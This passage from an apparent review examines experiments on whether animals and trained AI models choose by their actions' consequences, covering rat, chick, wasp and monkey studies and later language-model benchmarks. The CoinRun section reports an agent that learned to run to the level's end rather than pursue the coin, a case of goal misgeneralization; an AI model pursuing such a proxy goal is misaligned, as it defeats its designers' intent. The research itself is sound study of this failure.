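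Some later results fit this account and others don't. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats that had to press five times for each reward, with the lever always available, were still sensitive to devaluation after 43 sessions. But the rats in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* also stayed sensitive when a reward became available only every 90 seconds on average, even after hundreds of rewards. That study alternated between different schedules and rewards, which may have kept the rats attending to what each action produced.

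Experimenters have had much more trouble producing habits in people. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. Volunteers were less sensitive to the snack's loss of appeal after three days of training than after one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five experiments, two of them modelled on Tricomi's, and longer training did not make people less sensitive in any of them. In one of the snack experiments, pressing for the unwanted snack fell by 1.1 presses a second after one day of training and by 1.65 after three days. If anything, longer training made people more sensitive, whereas a habit would have made them less so.

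Someone who keeps pressing for a snack they are sick of may still have a reason, such as wanting to take some home. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, therefore replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, the length of training again made no difference. Those whose behaviour looked habitual were less likely to have understood that the outcome now lost them money. When the researchers reanalysed two earlier snack experiments, apparent habits were also more common where the devaluation had been less effective.

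There is at least one positive result. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, longer training on a game-like phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and won more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to form a habit, at least in people who are paying attention.

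De Wit and colleagues add that the test can't show why somebody fails it. A person who keeps working for something worthless may have a strong habit or a weak ability to act on goals. Researchers studying conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder had often taken failure as a sign of excessive habit.

### Choosing a whole sequence

Dezfouli and colleagues propose that some apparent habits are choices among sequences of actions. In a typical experiment, a rat presses the lever, goes to the food tray, returns to the lever and presses again. After hundreds of repetitions, it may stop choosing each movement and start choosing the whole sequence, much as people who mean to take off only their shoes sometimes take off their socks too. This makes planning quicker, because the rat compares a few sequences instead of working through every step.

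The drawback is that the rat evaluates a sequence by its usual overall result. In the sequence "go to the tray, then press again", the pellet comes in the middle. If the experimenter makes the pellet unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever, the sequence keeps its stored value, so the rat chooses it as before.

This account predicts that the rat will become sensitive to the pellet's value again if the sequence breaks down. Dezfouli and colleagues gave 20 rats about 450 sugar rewards each, paired the sugar with illness for half of them, and then let all 20 press an unrewarded lever for ten minutes. During the first five minutes, the two groups pressed about equally. During the last five, the rats that had been ill pressed significantly less, although they had not tasted the sugar during the test. A plain habit would also have weakened over the ten minutes, but it should have weakened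 equally in both groups.

The researchers concede that the absence of food also changed the situation, which alone might have made the rats start deliberating again. Their account does explain why rats trained with two levers tend to stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. If a rat sometimes presses the left lever after visiting the tray and sometimes the right, no fixed sequence can form. But a rival theory predicts the same result. It holds that two options of similar value give the rat a reason to keep comparing them.

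If Dezfouli and colleagues are right, a rat that fails the devaluation test may still be a chooser. An experimenter who tests only single actions would miss this, because the rat compares its options before it starts a sequence of actions.

### Making the action useless

To test the rat's belief about what it causes, an experimenter can leave the food as desirable as ever and change its relation to the lever. In *contingency degradation*, the rat starts to receive food whether or not it presses. A simple measure of how much pressing matters is

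ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 30% of the ten-second periods in which it presses and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.3. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the rat also gets one in 30% of the periods without a press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but ΔP is now zero. A rat that presses because of what pressing causes should slow down, but one that simply repeats actions that were followed by food need not.

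Free food may also fill the rat up or keep it at the tray. Experimenters can allow for this by training two actions that earn different foods and giving away only one of them. If the rat understands what each action causes, it should cut back mainly on the action that earns that food.

Devaluation and degradation tests can give different results for the same action. In *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency*, people learned to perform different actions for different outcomes. The experimenters then either stopped delivering the outcomes or delivered them regardless of what participants did. When they later devalued one outcome, participants still cut back on the action that had earned it, and neither treatment significantly reduced this effect of devaluation. Rescorla had found the same in rats whose actions had stopped producing food.

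So an action can depend on the value of an outcome that it no longer produces. To pass the devaluation test, an animal must remember which outcome went with which action, but it does not need an up-to-date belief about cause and effect. This is a good reason to treat Heyes and Dickinson's two requirements as separate tests.

A harsher procedure, called *omission*, cancels the food whenever the animal responds. Pigeons readily peck at a small light that signals food, even though pecking has no effect on whether the food comes. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon for which each peck cancelled the food. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing. As the light stopped predicting food, the pecking died away, so the food returned. The light then became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

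The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that failing at omission doesn't prove that an animal lacks beliefs about what it causes. If an animal still reaches food 30% of the time, it might reasonably keep believing that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't explain the pigeon, because it began pecking again after trials on which it had got food without pecking. A bird that chose its actions by their results would have learned from those trials not to peck the light. The reply seems right about this pigeon, but Allen and Bekoff's explanation could still apply to an animal that failed at a steady rate.

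### Food that runs away

The 30% in that objection referred to the chicks that Hershberger tested with a retreating food cup. He placed each chick in a narrow alley where a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, a 5 cm step towards it widened the gap by 5 cm, and a 5 cm step away narrowed it by 5 cm. A chick that started 7.6 cm from the cup could reach it by walking 7.6 cm away from it.

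Forty chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. In some groups only the cup moved, while in others everything the chick could see moved with it.

| What moved | Trials successful when it moved twice as far as the chick | Trials successful when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| All the visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

Weakness and lack of interest can't explain the failures. When Hershberger switched the motor off, chicks from the two struggling groups reached the cup on at least 97% of trials. The strangeness of a moving cup can't explain the failures either, since the chicks whose cup moved half as far hardly ever failed.

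The chicks that faced only a moving cup got better at reaching the food, then worse. They learned to walk to a piece of glittering tape that marked where the cup would meet them, then turn and eat. With practice they began to turn early, and once a chick had turned towards the cup, it drove the cup away by chasing it. By the end the chicks did little more than run back and forth after the cup.

One chick in the harder condition, No. 3, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the wall, held its head up and stepped sideways until the tape above the cup came into view. But whenever it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup out of reach, it chased the cup like the others. It had learned a routine that kept the cup out of sight, but it had not learned to control its usual way of approaching food.

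A chick's approach to food looks chosen because it is flexible in most of the ways people notice. The chick can set out from any distance, correct its course and run faster when it falls behind, but a control loop can do all of this too. In the chick's usual surroundings, walking towards food always brings it closer, so a chick that walked towards food only because doing so worked would behave just like one that approached automatically. Heyes and Dickinson argue more generally that evolution fits reactions to an animal's normal environment, where they will look rational, so an experimenter has to create an environment in which the reaction and the rational action differ.

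The chicks may also have been too young for a fair test. They were days old and lived in darkness except for five minutes in each hour, so they had very little experience of walking. Hershberger accepted that a control system able to reorganise itself could in principle overcome the reversal, given enough time. His results show that the chicks' approach was not sensitive to its consequences over 100 trials, but they don't show how an adult hen would behave.

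### The wasp that checks its burrow

The best-known story of an intervention showing that an animal's behaviour is mechanical is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes inside as if to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and goes inside again. In the popular version, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story for decades, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

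Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that one wasp went back inside forty times as he kept moving its cricket. But Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and it broke off the routine after its prey had been moved four, four and seven times. A popular science book of 1931 described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer whose 1963 retelling Dennett and Hofstadter quoted, seems to have taken the story from that book and left out the Peckhams.

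In the most systematic study that Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So an experimenter who tested only one wasp could have concluded either that the species always repeats the visit or that it can break out of the loop.

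Repeating the visit may not be a mistake, either. Some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that re-entering the burrow helped keep prey from getting stuck on the way in. An experimenter needs to know what the animal would lose by skipping a repeated action before treating that action as mindless.

The wasps that stopped repeating the visit are also weak evidence for choice, because a response that simply fades with repetition would disappear after four or five visits too. To distinguish choice from fading, researchers would have to make the visit useful for some wasps and useless for others, and see whether only the second group stops.

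### The two-step task

To pass the devaluation test, a rat has to combine two separately learned facts. It usually does so only once, because it learns within a few minutes at an unrewarded lever that pressing no longer works. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that poses a similar problem on every trial. Dezfouli and colleagues tested 15 people on a version of this task, for 270 rounds each.

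In each round the player chooses between two actions, A1 and A2, which lead to two slot machines, O1 and O2. About 70% of the time A1 leads to O1 and A2 to O2, and otherwise they lead to the opposite machines. The player then picks one of the machine's two arms and wins money or nothing. The chances of winning change over time, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose both machines currently seem worth 0.4. A player chooses A1, unusually lands on O2, and wins. What should the player choose next?

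A trial-and-error learner credits the action that came before the win. If the win raises its estimate for A1 to 0.6 and leaves A2 at 0.4, it repeats A1.

A planner credits the machine. O2 is now worth 0.6 and O1 is still worth 0.4, so the expected values are

- for A1: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46;
- for A2: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The planner switches to A2, even though A1 has just won. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of round:

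| Previous round | Trial and error | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual machine, win | repeat | repeat |
| Usual machine, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual machine, win | repeat | switch |
| Unusual machine, no win | switch | repeat |

The two strategies lead to different choices only after rounds with an unusual machine. Daw and colleagues found a mixture of the two, as did Dezfouli and colleagues. After a win, people were more likely to repeat their choice regardless of how they had reached the machine, but the route also affected their next choice, as expected if they were planning.

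The part of people's behaviour that looks like trial and error may come from choosing whole sequences of actions. Dezfouli and colleagues noticed that when people won and then repeated their opening action, they also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even if they had landed on the other machine, where that arm might be worse. Trial-and-error learning about single actions doesn't predict this pattern. People seem to have chosen "A1, then the left arm" as a unit and carried it out without checking which machine they had reached.

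De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that compared the two-step task with outcome devaluation. People who planned more in the task were also more sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common. The task's trial-and-error score was unrelated to devaluation, so it is doubtful that the score measures habit.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan argued in 2015 that even the planning pattern can come from a habit. Imagine an animal that remembers which machine it visited last and whether it won, and that treats this memory as a cue. Four rules are then enough:

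- after a win at O1, choose A1;
- after no win at O1, choose A2;
- after a win at O2, choose A2;
- after no win at O2, choose A1.

In the worked example, the animal has just won at O2, so it chooses A2, as the planner does. The rules match the planning column in every row of the table. Because each rule usually earns a reward, an animal could learn them by trial and error over thousands of trials without ever working out where any action leads. It would be a situation-action machine whose situation includes the previous trial.

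The danger is greatest with laboratory animals, which usually need long training before they can do the task. People can hear the rules first and play a few hundred rounds, so they have less chance to form such a habit. An experimenter can also check whether earlier trials influence the choice, since these four rules ignore them. But Akam and colleagues described a more elaborate strategy that would pass this check, in which the animal keeps a running guess about which machine is better and has a separate habit for each guess.

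A stronger check is to swap the usual destinations, so that A1 now mostly leads to O2. Once a planner has noticed the swap, a win at O2 should make it choose A1, while an animal using the four rules will keep choosing A2 until it has slowly learned new rules. The first trials after the swap are important because either animal may be doing well a few hundred trials later. Brain recordings can provide further evidence of whether an animal is considering where its options lead.

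### Seeing a signal and producing it

A planner also needs to distinguish events it observes from events it causes, such as a barometer needle that falls by itself from one that it pushes down. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues asked in 2006 whether rats understand this difference.

Blaisdell and his colleagues taught rats that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food. If a rat treats the light as the cause of both, hearing the tone gives it a reason to think that the light has come on and that food is due. Blaisdell explained to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that a rat that has turned on the tone by pressing a lever should no longer expect food, because it knows that its lever press caused the tone.

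For the test, the researchers put a new lever in the chamber. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* describes how pressing it produced the tone for some rats, while others heard the tone in the same pattern whatever they did. The rats that produced the tone poked their noses into the feeder less often when it sounded than the others did. Leising, Wong and colleagues point out in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* that a simple association between tone and food doesn't predict this difference, since the association would be the same whatever caused the tone.

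Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered a much simpler explanation. A rat can't press the lever and check the feeder at the same time. When they repeated the experiment and also counted lever presses, the rats pressed far more during tones they had produced themselves. The rats might therefore have visited the feeder less because they were busy pressing the lever, rather than because they were reasoning about the light.

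Blaisdell and colleagues included a comparison that partly answers the objection that pressing the lever interfered with visiting the feeder. They also paired a different sound directly with food, and rats that produced that sound with the lever visited the feeder about as often as rats that only heard it. If pressing always interfered, it should have reduced those visits too. But the direct pairing may have given the rats a stronger tendency to go to the feeder, which pressing would disrupt less, so competition between the two actions remains possible.

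Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, use the dispute as a test case for Morgan's Canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that we shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process when a simpler one explains its behaviour. The rule favours the competition explanation here, since rats can't be in two places at once whether or not they reason about causes.

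The lever press is also a problematic intervention because it changes where the rat is standing. A surgical intervention on the tone would change the rat's visits to the feeder only through the tone. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) add that researchers disagree about what counts as an intervention by a rat. Some count any goal-directed press, so by their definition a rat shows causal knowledge just by passing the devaluation test. Passing that test is a much weaker achievement than inferring that a light did not come on.

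Experimenters could reduce the competition by withdrawing the lever as soon as the tone starts and measuring feeder visits only after the rat has had time to move away. If rats still searched less for food after producing the tone themselves, the case for causal reasoning would be much stronger.

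## Brain recordings and stimulation during animal choices

In the two-step task, a rat that plans and a rat that follows the four rules can make the same choices. Their brain activity should differ before they move, because only the planner needs to represent both places it might go. Neuroscientists have looked for such representations by recording from the brains of animals making choices, and have used electric current to test whether the activity they find affects the choice.

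### Looking down both arms

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, are *place cells*, which each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can estimate the rat's position from the firing alone. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the estimated position moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other.

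*On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes the experiment in full. One maze had four T-junctions in a row, and after a wrong turn at the last one, the rat had to travel more than 3 metres before it could try again. The other maze had a single junction, and a high or low tone signalled which side would have food. Johnson recorded 237 neurons from three rats over four sessions. At the final junction, the position estimated from the recordings swept ahead of the rat 0.63 times per second on average, and each sweep lasted about 0.15 seconds. The sweeps went forwards much more than backwards, and into one arm at a time rather than both at once. They also occurred when a rat had turned the wrong way and did not hear the sound that normally announced food. The estimate then moved on towards the feeder or back towards the other arm.

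Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, call this preliminary evidence that some decisions involve thinking through where each option leads. "Preliminary" seems right, because a place cell's firing indicates a location but not how good it would be to go there. The rats also often chose well without any sweep that Johnson could detect. In one session a rat was right on 93% of its 61 laps, but Johnson detected only about one sweep every five laps, so more than 40 correct choices had no detected sweep. He recorded only 33 neurons in that session and may have missed some sweeps. It is also possible that a practised rat no longer needs to look ahead.

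### What else a sweep could be

A sweep down the left arm could be a memory of an earlier run. Brain activity also traced paths through the maze while rats rested at the feeders, which researchers usually interpret as a replay of past journeys. Johnson found bursts of very fast brain waves during replay but not at the junction, where a slower rhythm of about 7 cycles per second, called *theta*, was strong. So the sweeps at the junction differ from ordinary replay, but a rat could still recall its last visit to an arm without using the memory to choose.

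Sweeps might also be part of a general scan of the surroundings. In 2025 Vollan and colleagues reported sweeps in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. These sweeps point alternately left and right of the animal's path. The review *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* notes that they alternate even when animals forage in an open field, where there is no fork.

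Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether this scan could produce the pattern seen in mazes. They simulated an animal running along a T-maze. In every theta cycle, a point moved out ahead of the animal, 20 degrees to the left or right, regardless of the walls, and the simulated place cells responded to that point. When the researchers decoded the cells' activity in the usual way, which allows only positions on the track, they got sweeps down one arm and then the other. They then examined Vollan and colleagues' recordings from animals in a real maze. Entorhinal activity came before hippocampal activity, which alternated between left and right at the junction, on the way back, and at corners where the animal could go only one way.

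Alternating sweeps are therefore weak evidence of deliberation on their own. But an animal could still use a scan that runs all the time, just as a driver who checks the mirrors every few seconds uses what they show when changing lanes. The simulation also may not explain all of Johnson's results, because his rats had paused and their sweeps came less than once a second, while the simulated sweeps came in every theta cycle.

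Some sweeps carry information about where the animal wants to go. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026), rats moved from platform to platform to reach a goal. The researchers analysed about 32,000 sweeps from the five seconds before each choice. The sweeps pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after the researchers allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. But the rats didn't yet know which platforms would be available, so they can't have been comparing those options. They may have been keeping the goal in mind, or just paying more attention on the trials they got right.

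Disrupting the sweeps wouldn't show whether a rat uses them to evaluate its options, because, as Nakano and colleagues note, doing so also impairs memory formation. A rat that then chose badly might have failed to learn the maze. It would be more informative to prolong the sweeps into one arm and see whether the effect on the rat's choice depends on what is there. If the rat uses sweeps to evaluate its options, longer sweeps to the left should make it turn left more often when the food there is good, and less often after the experimenter has made that food unpleasant.

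### Two values in turn

The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, is a better place to look for the values of options. In a 2016 study, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis recorded groups of neurons there while two monkeys chose between pictures they had learned to associate with different rewards. The researchers used trials with a single picture to train a decoder, a program that identified the picture's value from the neurons' firing. They then applied the decoder, moment by moment, to trials with two pictures. The activity alternated between the patterns for the two pictures' values, and these changes predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver.

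This is close to what McCarthy hoped to see in his frog, which would run through the tastes of two flies before picking one. But the alternation might only follow the monkey's attention. *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, another study of two monkeys, found that neurons in this area encode the value of whichever item the monkey is attending to, even when it shifts its attention without moving its eyes. The researchers speculate that other areas read and compare these values. If so, the monkey still represents both options.

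Other recordings come closer to showing a comparison. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second option appeared, many orbitofrontal neurons encoded the difference between the two values.

### From recording to stimulation

Even a perfect recording can't establish that an animal uses the values its brain represents. Shi (2021) explains in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* that a value signal may reflect the animal's motivation, serve some behaviour other than choosing, or be a copy of a signal that another area computed. The signal could therefore predict choices without contributing to them. If an experimenter changes the activity on randomly selected trials and the choices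 change too, the activity can't be a mere by-product.

A change in an animal's choices is much stronger evidence of what a brain area does if the experimenter can predict the change from the values on offer. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off part of the orbital cortex while mice chose between juices. The mice's preferences shifted erratically and their choices became more variable. This shows that the area matters to the choices, but not what it contributes to them.

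Such a prediction is hard to make for the orbitofrontal cortex, because neurons that encode the value of one drink, for example grape juice, are mixed in with neurons that encode the value of another, such as tea, and a current excites both. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues addressed this problem by using the way these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. The same span of firing rates can cover a wide range of values in one session and a narrow range in another, so an extra spike per second stands for more value when the range is wide. If a current raises the firing of both groups equally, it should add more value to the drink with the wider range.

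Let ρ be the number of drops of juice B that the monkey treats as equal to one drop of juice A, and measure all values in drops of B. Let ΔV_A and ΔV_B be the two ranges of value, and f the increase in firing as a fraction of the neurons' full range. The current should then change ρ by

f × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B).

For example, suppose that ρ is normally 2 and that the current raises firing by a tenth of its range:

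| Range of A | Range of B | Value added to A | Value added to B | New ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The same current in the same place should therefore push the monkey towards A in one session and towards B in another.

The researchers tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. On about half the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamps for the one second that both offers were on the screen. The shift in choices correlated with the difference between the ranges in both animals, at 0.53 and 0.29. The direction of the effect is more impressive than the strength of the correlation, since the difference in ranges accounts for only about 28% of the variation between sessions in one monkey and 8% in the other. Some of this noise is expected, because the current doesn't work equally well every time, and about a quarter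 of these neurons fire *less* as value rises, so exciting them should work against the predicted effect.

### Did the current change only value?

The shift in choices under stimulation remained when the researchers looked only at sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. They checked this because the current might have confused the monkeys and made them fall back on the juice they usually picked, and the monkeys tended to pick juice A more often in sessions where A had the wider range. The researchers also ran some sessions back to back with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the shift still depended on the ranges. General excitement could explain why the monkeys responded faster under stimulation, but not why the favoured juice depended on the ranges.

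Stronger currents disturbed more than value. In another experiment, the offers appeared one after the other, and the researchers applied at least 100 microamps during one of them. Stimulation during the first offer biased monkeys towards the second, and stimulation during the second biased them towards the first. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, also made choices more variable. Shi interprets these results as disruption of both valuation and comparison. At 50 microamps, this experiment showed some of the same disruption as well as the range-dependent shift. So the current in the main experiment probably didn't act on value alone, even though a change in value best explains the pattern it produced.

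The main experiment also doesn't show where the monkeys compared the values. The orbitofrontal cortex has neurons that encode each offer's value, neurons that encode which juice the monkey chose, and neurons that encode the value of the chosen juice. Since the area encodes both the inputs and the result, the whole decision could plausibly take place there. In a 2022 follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa conclude that the area takes part in the comparison.

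### Goods or actions

Researchers also disagree about what the brain compares. A monkey that looks left to get grape juice might have compared grape juice with tea, or looking left with looking right. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a circuit in the orbitofrontal cortex compares goods. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, traces the rival view, that the brain compares actions, to a 1999 experiment by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher. In that experiment, the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex that help direct the eyes also varied with the size and probability of the reward for an eye movement.

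The strongest evidence that monkeys compare goods rather than movements is that many of their orbitofrontal neurons encode a juice's value regardless of where it appears or which movement gets it. The stimulation experiment with successive offers also supports this view. Both offers appeared in the centre of the screen, and the positions of the targets varied from trial to trial, so the monkeys couldn't prepare a particular eye movement as they saw the offers. Stimulation during the second offer still made their choices less consistent, as it would if they were already comparing juices.

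The evidence is less clear outside such tasks. Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of neurons in mice, but the mouse neurons encoded the options by location rather than by juice. Petracca notes that when options differ in the effort they require, the anterior cingulate cortex also seems to be involved, combining effort with reward. He also objects that animals in the wild seldom choose from a menu, since they have to move about to find their options, and an option's value depends partly on what it takes to get it. He favours a "distributed consensus" model, in which the brain compares goods and actions in several areas at once. Glimcher has suggested that a decision may begin as a comparison of goods and end as a comparison of actions.

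An animal could be a chooser on any of these views. The dispute matters more for deciding where to intervene and how to interpret the values found there. A value attached to "look left" might be only a record of how often looking left has led to a reward, which a trial-and-error learner would also have, whereas a value attached to grape juice at least concerns the outcome.

### The option-value test

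These experiments suggest a general procedure, the *option-value test*:

1. Find something inside the system that tracks the value of each of two options.
2. Change one of these values and leave the other alone.
3. Predict, from the size of the change, when the choice will switch.

Suppose a system values grape juice at 5 and tea at 3. Raising the value of tea to 4 should not change the system's choice of juice, but raising it to 6 should make the system choose tea. Animals choose less consistently, so an experimenter would look for a shift in the amounts of juice and tea at which the animal picks each drink half the time.

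The test also has to rule out a change that simply triggers the response "take the tea". If the experimenter has raised the value of tea, the animal should also favour tea over water and milk, whichever side the tea is on. Choices between water and milk should stay the same.

The 2020 experiment only approximates this test, because the current raised both values at once and the researchers had to rely on the difference between the two increases. In software, an experimenter may be able to change one value at a time. A simple thermostat fails at the first step, because nothing in it represents the value of having the heater on or off.

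A system that passes compares values, but those values may come from habit, since a trial-and-error learner that stores one number for each action would also pass. To test whether the values depend on what the options lead to, the experimenter can make one outcome less attractive, as in the devaluation experiments, and check whether its internal value falls before the animal encounters it again.

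## Behavioural experiments on trained models

Trained models are easier to experiment on than rats, because researchers can copy a model exactly, give each copy a different history and reset them all afterwards. They can't make a rat forget that its lever has stopped working. But language models, unlike rats, have been trained on text that describes many of the classic experiments and how people behaved in them, so a model may produce the expected result just by continuing a familiar story.

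### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck, because those suggest a lack of skill rather than a different goal.

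The number of coins collected is a poor guide to whether an agent is pursuing them, since an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 experiment used an invisible coin to estimate how often the agent would miss a coin if it were completely indifferent to it. The agent missed the real coin less often than this, so it may not have ignored coins altogether.

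*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that a small change in training removed the problem. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins wherever they were. Nothing in the original agent's training had required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Even the second agent may have been following a fixed rule, because the researchers never changed what the controls did.

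The 2023 experiment also included an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without reward information. It did better than the standard agent, and went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Its parameters could change during the test, as they do in any retraining.

### Adapting with fixed parameters

A network with a memory can adapt without retraining, as Jane Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 with the two-step task. They trained a recurrent network, which passes some of its activations from one step to the next, by ordinary trial and error, and then fixed its weights. The network still changed its choices from round to round as it won and lost, and after a win at an unusual machine it tended to switch its opening action, as a planner does. However, a network with a memory and long training could also have learned the four rules that imitate a planner.

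Large language models can adapt in a similar way, with the text of the conversation serving as the memory. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) sets out the difference from retraining. Write θ for the parameters, s for the current situation and C for the context, meaning everything the model has in front of it from earlier in the session:

- in retraining, the action comes from π_θ(s), and θ changes;
- in adaptation within a context, the action comes from π_θ(s, C), where θ stays the same and C grows.

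*Reward Is Enough* describes earlier work in which models improved in this way on slot-machine problems whose best arms were the opposite of those in training. The models can't have improved by remembering the answers.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, offer a simple way to find out where a change is stored, which is to give the model a *fresh start*, a new conversation with nothing carried over. A change stored in the context disappears, while a change in the parameters remains. If the system keeps notes that it rereads at the start of every conversation, the experimenter has to remove those too.

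A model that adapts and then forgets has still adapted, so fixed parameters alone are no reason to fail it on the changed-consequence test. But the adaptation may be simple. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a distance-calculating tool that suddenly rejected its usual setting, "mode 2", and returned an error message that gave mode 3 as the new setting. A model trained to imitate example solutions ignored the message. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, switched to mode 3, but it only had to copy the number from the message.

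### When nobody announces the change

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, made the task harder by not telling the models what had changed. They tested seven language models on jobs done by typing commands into a computer. An automated pipeline solved each job, listed the solution's assumptions, and then broke one of them, for example by making the solution's output folder read-only. The pipeline left the goal unchanged and kept the altered job only if the old solution now failed and a new one worked.

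Here are some of the results on the easiest of their three sets of jobs:

| Model | Success normally | Success after a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% |

Skill at the ordinary job poorly predicted how well a model adapted when the job was altered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 5 points below GPT-5.4-mini on the ordinary jobs but 12 points above it on the altered ones. The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, because the pipeline used that model to check that each altered job was solvable.

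Some of the drop may also come from the altered jobs simply being harder. To separate this from a failure to notice the change, Singh and colleagues ran a version in which the instructions stated what had changed but not what to do about it. They then calculated

recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (normal success − success when not told).

Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial share of the performance they had lost. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 50% and rose to 70% when told would have recovered two thirds of its loss. Yet the records of their attempts suggest that the models had often already seen evidence of the change. The weaker ones tended to repeat what had just failed and then give up. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model was "aware" of a change should therefore check both whether the error appeared on its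 screen and whether the model worked out what the error meant.

Task success can be misleading too. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave models three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. After one change to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, compared with 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But only a quarter of GPT-5.5's calls went to the reliable group. It mostly succeeded by calling other groups as well, without settling on the reliable one.

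Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for staying on the reliable group through successive changes rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while the scores of two weaker models barely changed. GPT-5.5 could evidently use the feedback once it had a policy. But that policy is a simple situation-action rule, so the high score does not show that the model compares what the tools would do.

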